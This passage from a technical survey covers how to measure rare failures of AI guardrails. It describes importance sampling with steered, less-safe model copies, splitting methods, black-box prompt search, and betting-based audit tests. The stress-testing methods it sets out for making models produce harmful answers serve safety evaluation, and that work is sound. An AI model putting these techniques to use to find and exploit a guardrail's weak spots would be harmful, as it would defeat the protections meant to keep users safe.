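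For a small failure rate $p$, the relative standard error of ordinary sampling with $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs. At the machine-judging prices in the first section, judging them would cost about 157,000 dollars, excluding the cost of running the guarded system. A rate of one in a billion takes about 100 billion runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

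### Chance in the input and chance in the response

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because an input that can cause it rarely does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests mostly vary the inputs and sample only one or a few responses to each. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

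Some of that rise could come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed.

Both kinds of chance matter in the running example. The filter misses 1.3% of the pool. Suppose the model behind it gives a harmful answer to each missed request once in 10,000 tries. A harmful answer would then occur about once in 770,000 requests. The evaluator can estimate the two rates separately and multiply them, but has to measure the model's rate on requests that get past the filter, because the model may handle those worse than the rest.

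### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

Take one request, and let $p(y)$ be the model's probability of giving response $y$. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling draws responses from a different model, the proposal, which gives harmful responses much more often. If the proposal's probabilities are $q(y)$, multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ gives

$$\mu = \sum_y p(y)h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

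where $\mu$ is the failure probability and the $y_i$ are draws from the proposal. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight of a draw. It corrects for uneven sampling as the weights in active testing do, but it compares the probabilities of two models instead of chances within a pool. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original model can.

Suppose a model fails on a request once in a million tries, and its harmful answers either follow a disclaimer or take the form of a story. The table compares two proposals that both produce harmful answers half the time.

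| Harmful answer | Original model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a disclaimer | 0.2 in a million | 10% | 0.000002 | 50% | 0.0000004 |
| As a story | 0.8 in a million | 40% | 0.000002 | 0.001% | 0.08 |

With 200 draws, the balanced proposal produces about 100 failures and estimates the rate with a relative standard error of 7%. Ordinary sampling would need 200 million draws to match that.

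The lopsided proposal almost never produces a story. In 998 tests out of 1,000, the estimate is about 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 7%. In the other two, a single story adds 0.08/200 to the estimate, raising it to about 400 in a million. These errors cancel over many tests, so the estimate is unbiased, but the result of any single test is not useful.

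Long responses make such weights likely, because the weight is the product of the ratios for every token (a word or part of one). If the original model favours each of 100 tokens by just 10% more than the proposal does, the weight is about 14,000. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

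Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's draws that fail, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original model's. Making the proposal favour failures more strongly raises $r$ but can also raise $\chi^2$.

The observed weights can't rule out a large $\chi^2$. In nearly every test with the lopsided proposal, all the failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, looks perfect.

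Judge errors are also much more damaging here. The original model nearly always refuses, and both proposals refuse half the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal as harmful among 200 draws, the estimate would rise to 1%, or 10,000 times the true rate. A person should read the flagged responses with the largest weights.

### A less safe copy of the model

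Angell and colleagues make their proposal by copying the model under test and shifting the copy's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then bring the copy closer to the original by mixing in some of the original's token probabilities, which limits each token's ratio. With a 10% share, no ratio can exceed 10. They also switch back to the original after the first few tokens, so that the weight stops changing. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests sets the strength of the shift, the share and the switching point.

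With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples on all five models. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, with about 500 being enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, using 20 leading questions for each trait, the method also matched or beat ordinary sampling on flattery and made-up facts.

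These checks only cover failure rates down to about one in 10,000. If ordinary sampling finds one failure in 10,000 responses, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5 to 557 in a million. The comparison leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failures. Some estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. That estimate could be correct, or the proposal could have missed the main way of failing.

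The probability of failure can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the same request, the most harmful had an estimated failure probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher than the original wording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A developer who wants a failure rate for deployment therefore has to average over many requests and wordings, however precisely each one is measured.

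Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, mostly the appearance of a given word in a short text. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event, penalizing it for differing from the original. They tested the method on 50-token texts by the small model GPT-2, using events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. With about 1,100 samples, 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling needed 92 million samples for the same accuracy. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less computation.

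That much computation makes the method a poor choice for more common events. It took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling for a three-word sequence that appeared in 0.26% of texts. It also needs a training signal that covers every way the event can happen, which is easy to write for a word but much harder for harmful advice.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting methods avoid the likelihood ratio. They define a series of increasingly severe levels, estimate the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiply those chances together. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. With 1,000 independent runs per step, the estimate would have a relative standard error of 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match that. In practice, the runs are less informative because many at the later levels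 branch from the same few earlier runs.

Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies a related idea to partly written responses:

1. Start many responses with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Let the original model extend each of them by a few tokens.
3. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Copy responses in thinly populated groups and drop some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.
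5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose two of 100 partial responses look promising, so their group has a total weight of 0.02. After resampling, the promising and ordinary groups have 50 responses each, so each promising response has a weight of 0.0004 and each ordinary one 0.0196. If five of the promising responses end in failure and no others do, the estimate is 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it noisy because a failure from the ordinary group would count 49 times as much as one from the promising group.

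A judge's score isn't very informative when a response is only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues group responses by the model's internal activations at first and switch to the judge's score later. They first tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often a story turned toxic. The comparison included the method of Angell and colleagues and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to steer partial responses towards a target. Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples. The table gives the results for one prompt. The row for ordinary sampling is calculated from the reference rate.

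| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that estimated zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

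The last version's average is within 4% of the reference, but that is partly luck. The reference comes from about a million samples with only 13 failures, so it is uncertain by about 28%. The standard deviations are more informative. By that measure, the best version of Weighted Ensemble was as precise as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples, and the other three methods were less precise than ordinary sampling. Those three rarely failed to find at least one failure, though, which may matter more to someone who can run only one test.

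On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples, Weighted Ensemble helped more when failures were rarer. For a request with a failure rate of 0.25%, the average of five Weighted Ensemble runs was off by 26%, compared with 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. For two requests with failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the errors were 14% and 16%, compared with 31% and 44%. For those two requests, though, ordinary sampling with the same budget should vary no more than Weighted Ensemble did.

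Weighted Ensemble also has an advantage if the developer later widens the definition of harm. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt after sampling, which raised the true rate more than sixfold. Using the old samples, the versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations still gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. Estimates from the two methods with proposals were about 60% too low, because their sampling had been concentrated on the original definition.

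### Rare inputs and internal activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token as its next token. The model always picks its top-ranked token, so only the input is random. Searching over text for such inputs often finds none and returns an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu search over the model's final-layer activations instead. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, draw a population from it, and apply splitting. The score at each level is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token.

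The tests covered 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, on models with one, two and four layers. The estimates centred on the true values but varied widely from token to token. Estimates from an older activation method, which recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, varied less but tended to be too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

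Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$ by

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero. They rescale the score so that the rarest events count equally. With $\alpha = 1.5$, being ten times too high costs about the same as being ten times too low, and the new method won on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. With $\alpha = 2$, the underestimate costs nearly five times as much, and the older method won. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

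We can't yet infer much about a real guardrail from either result, because the inputs were strings of independent random tokens, the models were tiny, and some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any possible text.

### Systems that show only their answers

Most of these methods need access that a closed system doesn't give.

| Method | Source of chance | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
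| Importance sampling with a steered or retrained copy | Responses to one input | Model weights and token probabilities |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by activations | Responses to one input | Activations, and the ability to continue partial responses |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by judge's score | Responses to one input | The ability to continue partial responses |
| Splitting in activation space | Inputs | Final-layer activations |
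| Splitting over prompts | Inputs | Prompts and responses only |

The last row describes RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a small open model's map of its vocabulary. It runs 1,000 such prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and makes small changes to their numbers, accepting only changes that keep the response's severity above the current level. Each further level takes 900 runs.

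Eshra and colleagues used it to measure how often models produce extremely long output. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000. From 3,700 runs, they estimated the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens at 3.4 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would have found about one case. On four setups with open models, the average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

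The prompts are artificial, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The results can be used to compare systems on the same prompts, but they don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

Splitting also needs a severity score that rises gradually. Output length does, but a guardrail that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" has no intermediate levels. An evaluator could instead use a judge's harm score, provided refusals don't all score zero.

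A closed filter around an open model is easier to test because the likelihood ratio depends only on the model that writes the response. The evaluator can therefore draw responses from a less safe copy of that model, run each through the filter, and count the harmful ones that get through as failures.

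## When to stop, and what an adaptively chosen sample can prove

Most of the error bars so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of probes in advance. An evaluator who pays for every probe would rather stop once the results are clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this, or choosing each probe on a hunch about where the guardrail is weak. Tests based on betting allow both, but they usually need stronger evidence, and their conclusions are narrower than they may sound.

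### Checking after every probe

Suppose a developer claims that a guardrail fails on at most 10% of requests. The usual check is a p-value, which is the chance of seeing at least this many failures if the failure rate were exactly 10%. An evaluator who fixes the number of probes beforehand, tests once, and rejects the claim if the p-value is 5% or less will reject a true claim at most one time in 20. Recalculating the p-value after every probe makes a false alarm more likely, because each recalculation is another opportunity for one. The table shows the exact false alarm rates for a guardrail that fails on exactly 10% of requests, so that every rejection is a mistake.

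| Probes | False alarms, one test at the end | False alarms, test after every probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 13.5% |

(The single test stays below 5% because failures come in whole numbers.)

The false-alarm rate keeps rising with more probes. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that a false alarm typically becomes certain if the sample can grow without limit. Checking the results less often helps, but not enough. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* reports a false-alarm rate of up to 14.3% in simulations with five checks, ten observations apart.

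Banning evaluators from checking results partway through wouldn't work well, since readers can rarely tell from a finished report when the evaluator looked. Ramdas and Wang argue for statistical tests that remain valid however often the evaluator checks.

### A bet against the claim

Now suppose the developer makes a stronger claim, that the guardrail passes at least 90% of requests in every sizeable group. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against this claim on every probe. The bet assumes that the group under test passes only 70% of the time. Each result multiplies the evaluator's wealth by its probability under the bet, divided by its probability if the pass rate were 90%:

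$$\text{failure: } \frac{0.30}{0.10} = 3, \qquad \text{pass: } \frac{0.70}{0.90} \approx 0.78.$$

If the true pass rate is 90%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0.78 = 1$, so the game is fair. If the true rate is 95%, the average is 0.89 and the evaluator tends to lose money. As long as the developer's claim is true, the evaluator cannot make a profit on average, however they switch between groups.

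Four failures and five passes bring the wealth to $3^4 \times 0.78^5$, or about 23. The evaluator can then reject the claim, because a wealth of 20 or more corresponds to an error rate of 5%.

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. It applies to any e-process, meaning a record of wealth that never goes below zero and whose average is at most 1 at whatever moment the bettor stops, as long as the claim under test is true. For such a process,

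$$\Pr\left(\text{wealth ever reaches } \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor always stops on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average wealth at stopping would exceed $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, which is impossible in a fair game. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. A test with this kind of guarantee is called anytime-valid.

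An anytime-valid test usually requires stronger evidence than one with a fixed sample size. If the evaluator had planned exactly nine probes, four failures would have given a p-value of 0.008, whereas the anytime-valid equivalent, 1 divided by the wealth, is 0.043. Part of the difference arises because the anytime-valid test is stricter than necessary. With this bet, the false-alarm rate is about 3.3%, below the allowed 5%, even if the evaluator never stops probing, because the wealth usually jumps past 20 without landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an evaluator who commits to a maximum number of probes can use a lower threshold, but may lose the guarantee by continuing beyond that number. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that e-processes often lose a lot of power when the maximum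 is fixed.

Stopping early can more than make up for this. Ramdas and Wang give the example of deciding whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. The best test with a fixed number of flips needs 280. A sequential test that rejects the fair coin when the wealth reaches 20, and gives up when it falls to 0.05, needs about 138 flips on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. If the coin instead lands heads 55% of the time, the average is 235, so most of the saving disappears when the two options are hardest to tell apart.

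A second team can also continue from the first team's wealth, even if it decides to do so only after seeing the first team's results. With p-values, that decision would be a form of peeking.

### Choosing groups, not single requests

The bets stay fair only if the evaluator chooses the group and the size of the bet before seeing the result, and then draws the probe at random from that group. The group can depend on everything that has happened so far.

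Picking individual requests breaks the second rule, so a few misses found by a search don't show that a filter fails on a sizeable group. Suppose a filter always misses the same 30 requests in a pool of 10,000, and "sizeable" means at least 5% of the pool. Even in a group of 500 that contained all 30, the filter would handle 94% of the requests correctly, so the developer's claim is true. But an evaluator who resent three known misses would have a wealth of 27 and would wrongly reject the claim.

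In the running example, the rarely tested language counts as a sizeable group if the minimum size is 1% of the pool. An evaluator who probes only that language and bets on 70% would reject the claim after about 12 probes on average, and would do so within nine probes a little over half the time.

If the minimum is 5%, the evaluator could combine the rare language with 400 paraphrased requests. This larger group passes 88% of the time, which still violates the claim, but a bet on a 70% pass rate would lose wealth. Even a bet on exactly 88% would need about 1,400 probes to reach a wealth of 20, because failure rates of 10% and 12% produce similar results. A budget of 200 probes is enough to prove a large weakness in a known group, but not a marginal one.

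### The model's null and the auditor's null

Rejecting the developer's claim establishes that a failure region exists, but failing to reject it might mean either that the guardrail is sound or only that the evaluator looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between these possibilities by testing two null hypotheses, which are statements that a test tries to reject.

The model's null hypothesis is the developer's claim that every group above the minimum size has an average score of at least $q$. Rejecting it means the system has failed the audit.

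The auditor's null is that the person or program choosing the groups will have settled on groups that score below $q$ by the time a budget of $m$ probes is used, and will keep choosing such groups from then on. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. The evaluator runs both bets at once and stops when either reaches 20. The two nulls can't both be true, since an auditor can't settle on a failing group if none exists, so testing both doesn't raise the overall risk of a false rejection above 5%.

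However, both nulls can be false. This happens when a failure region exists but the auditor doesn't find it. A flawed system can then pass correctly, in the sense that the auditor did not settle on a failing group.

A pass therefore shows that the system is robust only if the auditor is certain to find any failure region eventually. Zhou and colleagues call such an auditor asymptotically consistent, and prove that the two nulls then become exact opposites as $m$ grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a suitable learning model can qualify, and so can some methods based on upper confidence bounds. But the theorem applies only in the limit. An auditor who would find the region after 10,000 probes may well miss it in 40.

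### Why a pass has to wait for the budget

The test can declare a failure after three probes, since three straight failures bring the wealth to 27, but it can't reliably declare a pass before probe $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that any anytime-valid test that keeps the risk of wrongly declaring a pass to 5% has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring one before then.

To see why, suppose two auditors choose the same groups for the first 39 probes. At probe 40, the budget limit, one moves to a failing group and stays there, while the other never finds one. Their results through probe 39 have the same probabilities, so no test of those results can tell the auditors apart. A rule that often passed the system early under the unsuccessful auditor would pass it equally often under the successful one, where the pass would be wrong.

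The bet against the auditor's null therefore starts at probe $m$ and now favours high pass rates. With a threshold of 90% and a bet on 97%, each pass multiplies the wealth by $0.97/0.90 \approx 1.08$ and each failure multiplies it by $0.03/0.10 = 0.3$. The wealth reaches 20 after 40 passes in a row. With a budget of 40 probes, the guardrail can pass at probe 79 at the earliest.

That verdict supports only the conclusion that at least one group chosen from probe 40 onwards was at or above the threshold. Others may have been below it.

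An auditor who draws requests at random from the running example's whole pool would typically declare a pass after about 90 probes, because the filter handles 98.7% of the pool correctly. Yet the filter misses 40% of requests in the rare language, and an auditor who knew to test that language would fail it after about a dozen probes.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger $m$ when the risks are high or the failure regions may be small. They also suggest matching $m$ to the number of cases a typical user would try. A pass would then mean roughly that such a user is unlikely to encounter a failure region.

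### Betting while still learning

An auditor who doesn't know the failure region has to find it while betting, and the early bets reduce the wealth. With the bet on 70%, 40 straight passes would cut the wealth to 0.00004. Even if the auditor then found a group like the rare language, raising the wealth to 20 would take about 45 more probes.

Zhou and colleagues address this by dividing the stake among bets that start at different times. With an equal split across 50 starting points, the bet that starts at probe 41 has 1/50 of the stake and needs to grow a thousandfold, which takes about 24 probes. The total is still an e-process, because a weighted average of fair bets is fair.

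The auditor can also adapt the size of the bet by estimating the pass rate from earlier results instead of always assuming 70%. A poor estimate slows the growth of the wealth, but the bet remains fair as long as it depends only on earlier results.

### Simulated exam questions and clinical notes

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated a model that answered chemistry questions less accurately than those in the other subjects. Its accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the most severe version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. Each audit used an accuracy threshold of 85%, a minimum group size of 5%, $m = 40$, and at most 250 observations. They repeated each audit 100 times.

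An auditor who knew the failure region could reject the null hypothesis for the model after as few as 15 to 25 observations. The automated auditor did not know the subjects, so it trained small neural networks on embeddings of the questions and picked questions from the group with the lowest predicted accuracy. The version with both adaptive bet sizes and divided stakes detected the flaw most often.

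Two weaker auditors often rejected the auditor's null, and so passed the system, when the simulated model had a failure region. One sampled the known categories evenly, and the other followed a model trained beforehand on 30 questions without updating it. Zhou and colleagues note that these verdicts are mathematically correct but readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness.

Every method usually declared a pass on a simulated model with no failure region, but the better auditors took substantially longer. A good auditor keeps returning to the weakest groups, where scores are closest to the threshold, so evidence for a pass builds up slowly. An unusually quick pass may therefore be due more to how the auditor chose its inputs than to the quality of the system.

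The second experiment used real errors, made by a language model extracting information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. With 28 categories per note, this gave 2,268 comparisons with human annotations. The model agreed with the humans 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Although the average exceeded the 83% threshold, 11 of the 28 categories fell below it.

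The automated auditor received only embeddings of the notes and category definitions, but it learned to sample weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The version with adaptive bets and divided stakes again did best, apart from an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

These were favourable targets for a search. Chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions, and more than a third of the clinical categories fell below the threshold. With a minimum group size of 5%, neither experiment tested whether an auditor could find a group as small as the rare language, which makes up 1% of the filter's pool.

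### Following an average

The audit can't estimate the average failure rate, because that still requires knowing each input's chance of being selected. With uniform sampling, the simplest case, the evaluator can show that the filter's failure rate is below 5% by testing the claim that it is at least 5% and betting that it is 1%. Each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.04 and each failure by 0.2. Since the true rate is 1.3%, the wealth would reach 20 after about 150 probes on average. Showing that the rate is below 3% would take about 510 probes, well over the budget.

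An evaluator can build a confidence sequence, an interval updated after each probe, by running a separate bet against every possible value of the average. The interval contains the values whose bets have not yet reached 20. With 95% probability, it contains the true average at every step, whereas the guarantee for a fixed-budget interval holds only at the planned end of the test.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extend this to adaptive querying. They reuse the predictions and the estimate $\phi_t$ of Factorized Active Querying, which divides the surprise in each answer by the number of questions $N$ times that question's chance of selection. For each candidate value $m$ of the average (here no longer the audit budget), an answer multiplies the wealth by

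$$1 + \lambda_t(\phi_t - m),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. If $m$ is the true average, $\phi_t - m$ averages zero and the game is fair, even if the predictions are wrong.

Very small selection chances weaken these bets. The wealth must never go below zero, so the bet has to be small enough to survive the worst possible answer. If $h$ is the smallest chance given to any question, a wrong answer could push $\phi_t$ down to nearly $-1/(Nh)$, and the largest safe bet that the average exceeds $m$ is

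$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{m + \frac{1}{Nh}}.$$

For $m = 0.5$ and uniform sampling, $Nh = 1$ and the limit is 0.67. If the least likely question has only a twentieth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, the limit falls to 0.05, about a fourteenth as much. The evaluator has to bet cautiously on every question because of a few that will probably never be drawn.

Hsu and Shekhar also tried a likelihood-ratio bet, which doesn't divide by the selection chance. It is less sensitive to small selection chances but more sensitive to bad predictions, and it takes more computation.

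They tested both on simulated models answering 500 questions, and counted how many questions it took to narrow the interval to target widths between 5 and 15 percentage points. The five kinds of simulated model had average accuracies from 16% to 94%, and some resembled the older models much more than others. No querying rule was always best. Uniform sampling was often competitive, and combined with the simpler bets it did well for all five kinds. In a separate test where the evaluator knew every question's true chance of a correct answer, choosing questions to make the simpler bets grow fastest still did much worse than uniform sampling.

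These results are preliminary. Each setting in the five-model comparison had only 16 runs, too few to check a 95% guarantee closely. The program also tested a grid of 400 candidate values instead of every possible one, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut is not valid in general.

Uneven sampling has done better in larger tests. *CELEUS* (2026) combines predictions from a small language model with selection probabilities that never fall below 40% of the uniform probability, which limits the damage to the bets. The table shows the median number of labels needed for a 95% interval 5 percentage points wide.

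| Task | Questions in pool | Standard bets, uniform sampling | *CELEUS* without predictions or uneven sampling | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| News topics | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard bets. Much of that reduction came from building the interval differently, so that it also counts the answers already known. Adding the predictions and uneven sampling cut the number of labels by a further 18% to 37%.

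In a simulation where the evaluator stopped at the target width, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier adaptive method, missed the true value 16.1% of the time and those from *CELEUS* missed it 2.1%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval, but its guarantee covers only groups fixed in advance.

Even the lowest of these label counts is about 16 times the filter's budget of 200. The intervals also allow for the pool being a random sample of a wider population of requests. For a pool of 10,000, that allowance would add about 3 percentage points to the width, however many probes the evaluator ran. An evaluator who only wants the failure rate in the pool can leave the allowance out.

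## What happens when the surrogate is wrong

Betting tests keep their error guarantee even if the surrogate predicts badly, but they then need more probes. A bad surrogate does more harm to most other methods. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that an experimenter relies on the model twice, first to choose the experiments and then to interpret them. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, warn that a wrong model can lead the experimenter to keep running similar experiments and collect poor data.

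### Four faults

A surrogate is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes how the guarded system behaves. For example, the response model with a single ability is misspecified for a filter with one isolated hole, because no level of ability fits that filter. More probes reduce such a surrogate's uncertainty but don't correct the misspecification.

A prior taken from dissimilar systems is a milder problem. The surrogate is still correct for some parameter values, and enough new results will outweigh the prior, though 200 may be too few. The surrogate can also be overconfident, making firm predictions about inputs unlike any in its data. Finally, the judge may supply wrong labels even when the surrogate is sound.

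| Fault | Reweighted estimate | Model-based estimate | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | Unbiased but more variable | Biased, however many probes | Misses failures the surrogate can't represent |
| Prior from unlike systems | Unbiased but more variable | Biased until new results outweigh the prior | Starts in the wrong places |
| Overconfidence without data | Unbiased, with a few huge weights | Biased, with too small an error bar | Leaves whole groups untested |
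| Wrong labels | Biased, and often more variable | Biased | Collects the judge's mistakes |

A surrogate that assumes the wrong distribution can be harmless. ProEval, for example, treats pass/fail results as normally distributed, which they can't be. Huang and colleagues tried a Gaussian process designed for two outcomes, and its errors on two reasoning datasets were 16.5 and 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 for the normal version with tuned embeddings. The two-outcome model has no exact solution, and the approximations it needs may have added more error than the wrong distribution did.

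### One badly misjudged group

Suppose we actively test the filter as before, drawing 200 requests with replacement, each with probability proportional to the square root of its predicted miss rate. If the surrogate predicts all three groups' miss rates correctly, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points. Now suppose it is right about the plain and paraphrased requests but predicts a miss rate of 0.01%, instead of the true 40%, for requests in the rarely tested language, perhaps because every earlier guardrail blocked them.

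Each rare-language request now has about 0.12 times its chance under uniform sampling, so a failure there has a weight of 8.4. Let $\hat p_i$ be a request's predicted miss rate and $p_i$ its true one. The average of $\sqrt{\hat p_i}$ over the pool is 0.0839, the average of $p_i/\sqrt{\hat p_i}$ is 0.4838, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0839 \times 0.4838 - 0.013^2}{200}} \approx 0.0142.$$

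The rare language contributes 0.4 of the 0.4838, although it makes up only 1% of the pool. The standard error of 1.42 points is much worse than the 0.80 from uniform sampling. A uniform sample of 64 probes would give the same standard error.

The estimate is still unbiased, averaging out to the true value of 1.3%, but few individual tests come close to it. In 79% of tests, no probe is in the rare language, and the estimate averages 0.9%. In another 12%, at least one probe is in that language, but all of them pass. In the remaining 9%, at least one fails and adds 4.2 points, so the estimate is typically 5% or more.

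An evaluator can't detect the problem from the error bar. Among tests that miss the rare language, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.59 points, slightly less than with the correct surrogate. A typical evaluator would therefore report a lower failure rate and a slightly smaller error bar than someone using the correct surrogate.

Drawing some of the probes uniformly helps a great deal.

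| Share drawn uniformly | Standard error, surrogate right | Standard error, surrogate wrong | Chance of no rare-language probe, surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 points | 1.42 points | 79% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 1.14 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.63 | 1.01 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 13% |

When half the draws are uniform, sampling with the wrong surrogate does only slightly worse than fully uniform sampling. If the surrogate is right, the evaluator loses 0.02 points of precision, which about 6% more probes would restore. An evaluator who has any doubt about the surrogate should accept that loss.

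Giving every candidate a minimum chance of selection is a weaker protection. Berrada and colleagues set the minimum at a tenth of the uniform chance, which would change nothing here because the rare language's chance is already slightly higher. The original active testing method's minimum of one fifth would reduce the standard error to 1.16 points.

Only a very large mistake does this much harm. Active testing beats uniform sampling as long as the surrogate predicts a rare-language miss rate above about 0.3%, and even 0.3% is more than 100 times too low. If the surrogate failed to distinguish the rare language from plain requests and predicted 0.5% for both, the standard error would be 0.76 points.

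### The same mistake without reweighting

Suppose the evaluator instead uses a model-based estimate, with 150 probes for plain requests, 50 for paraphrases, and the surrogate's 0.01% for the rare language. The estimate averages 0.9%, which is 0.4 percentage points too low. Combined with a sampling error of 0.59 points, this bias gives a root mean square error of 0.71 points.

With 200 probes, the estimate that omits the 40 worst failures has half the error of the reweighted estimate and slightly less than uniform sampling. The bias from omitting those failures is smaller than the noise from sampling uniformly. But the bias stays at 0.4 points as the budget grows, so uniform sampling becomes more accurate beyond about 370 probes. The bias also always makes the filter look safer than it is.

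A search that ranks requests by predicted miss rate does worst. It sends all 200 probes to paraphrases and finds about ten failures, while someone who knew the true rates would find about 45. A larger budget barely helps, because the search would try all 9,900 other requests before reaching the rare language.

Tests of language models also favour reweighting when the surrogate is crude. In Berrada and colleagues' tests, the surrogate estimator usually did much worse than LURE, although it was accurate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on hate speech. They never retrained the surrogate, so new labels didn't change its estimate. The surrogate estimator beat LURE in the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, but there the surrogate learned from each new label. LURE is generally the better choice for an evaluator without the budget to retrain the surrogate.

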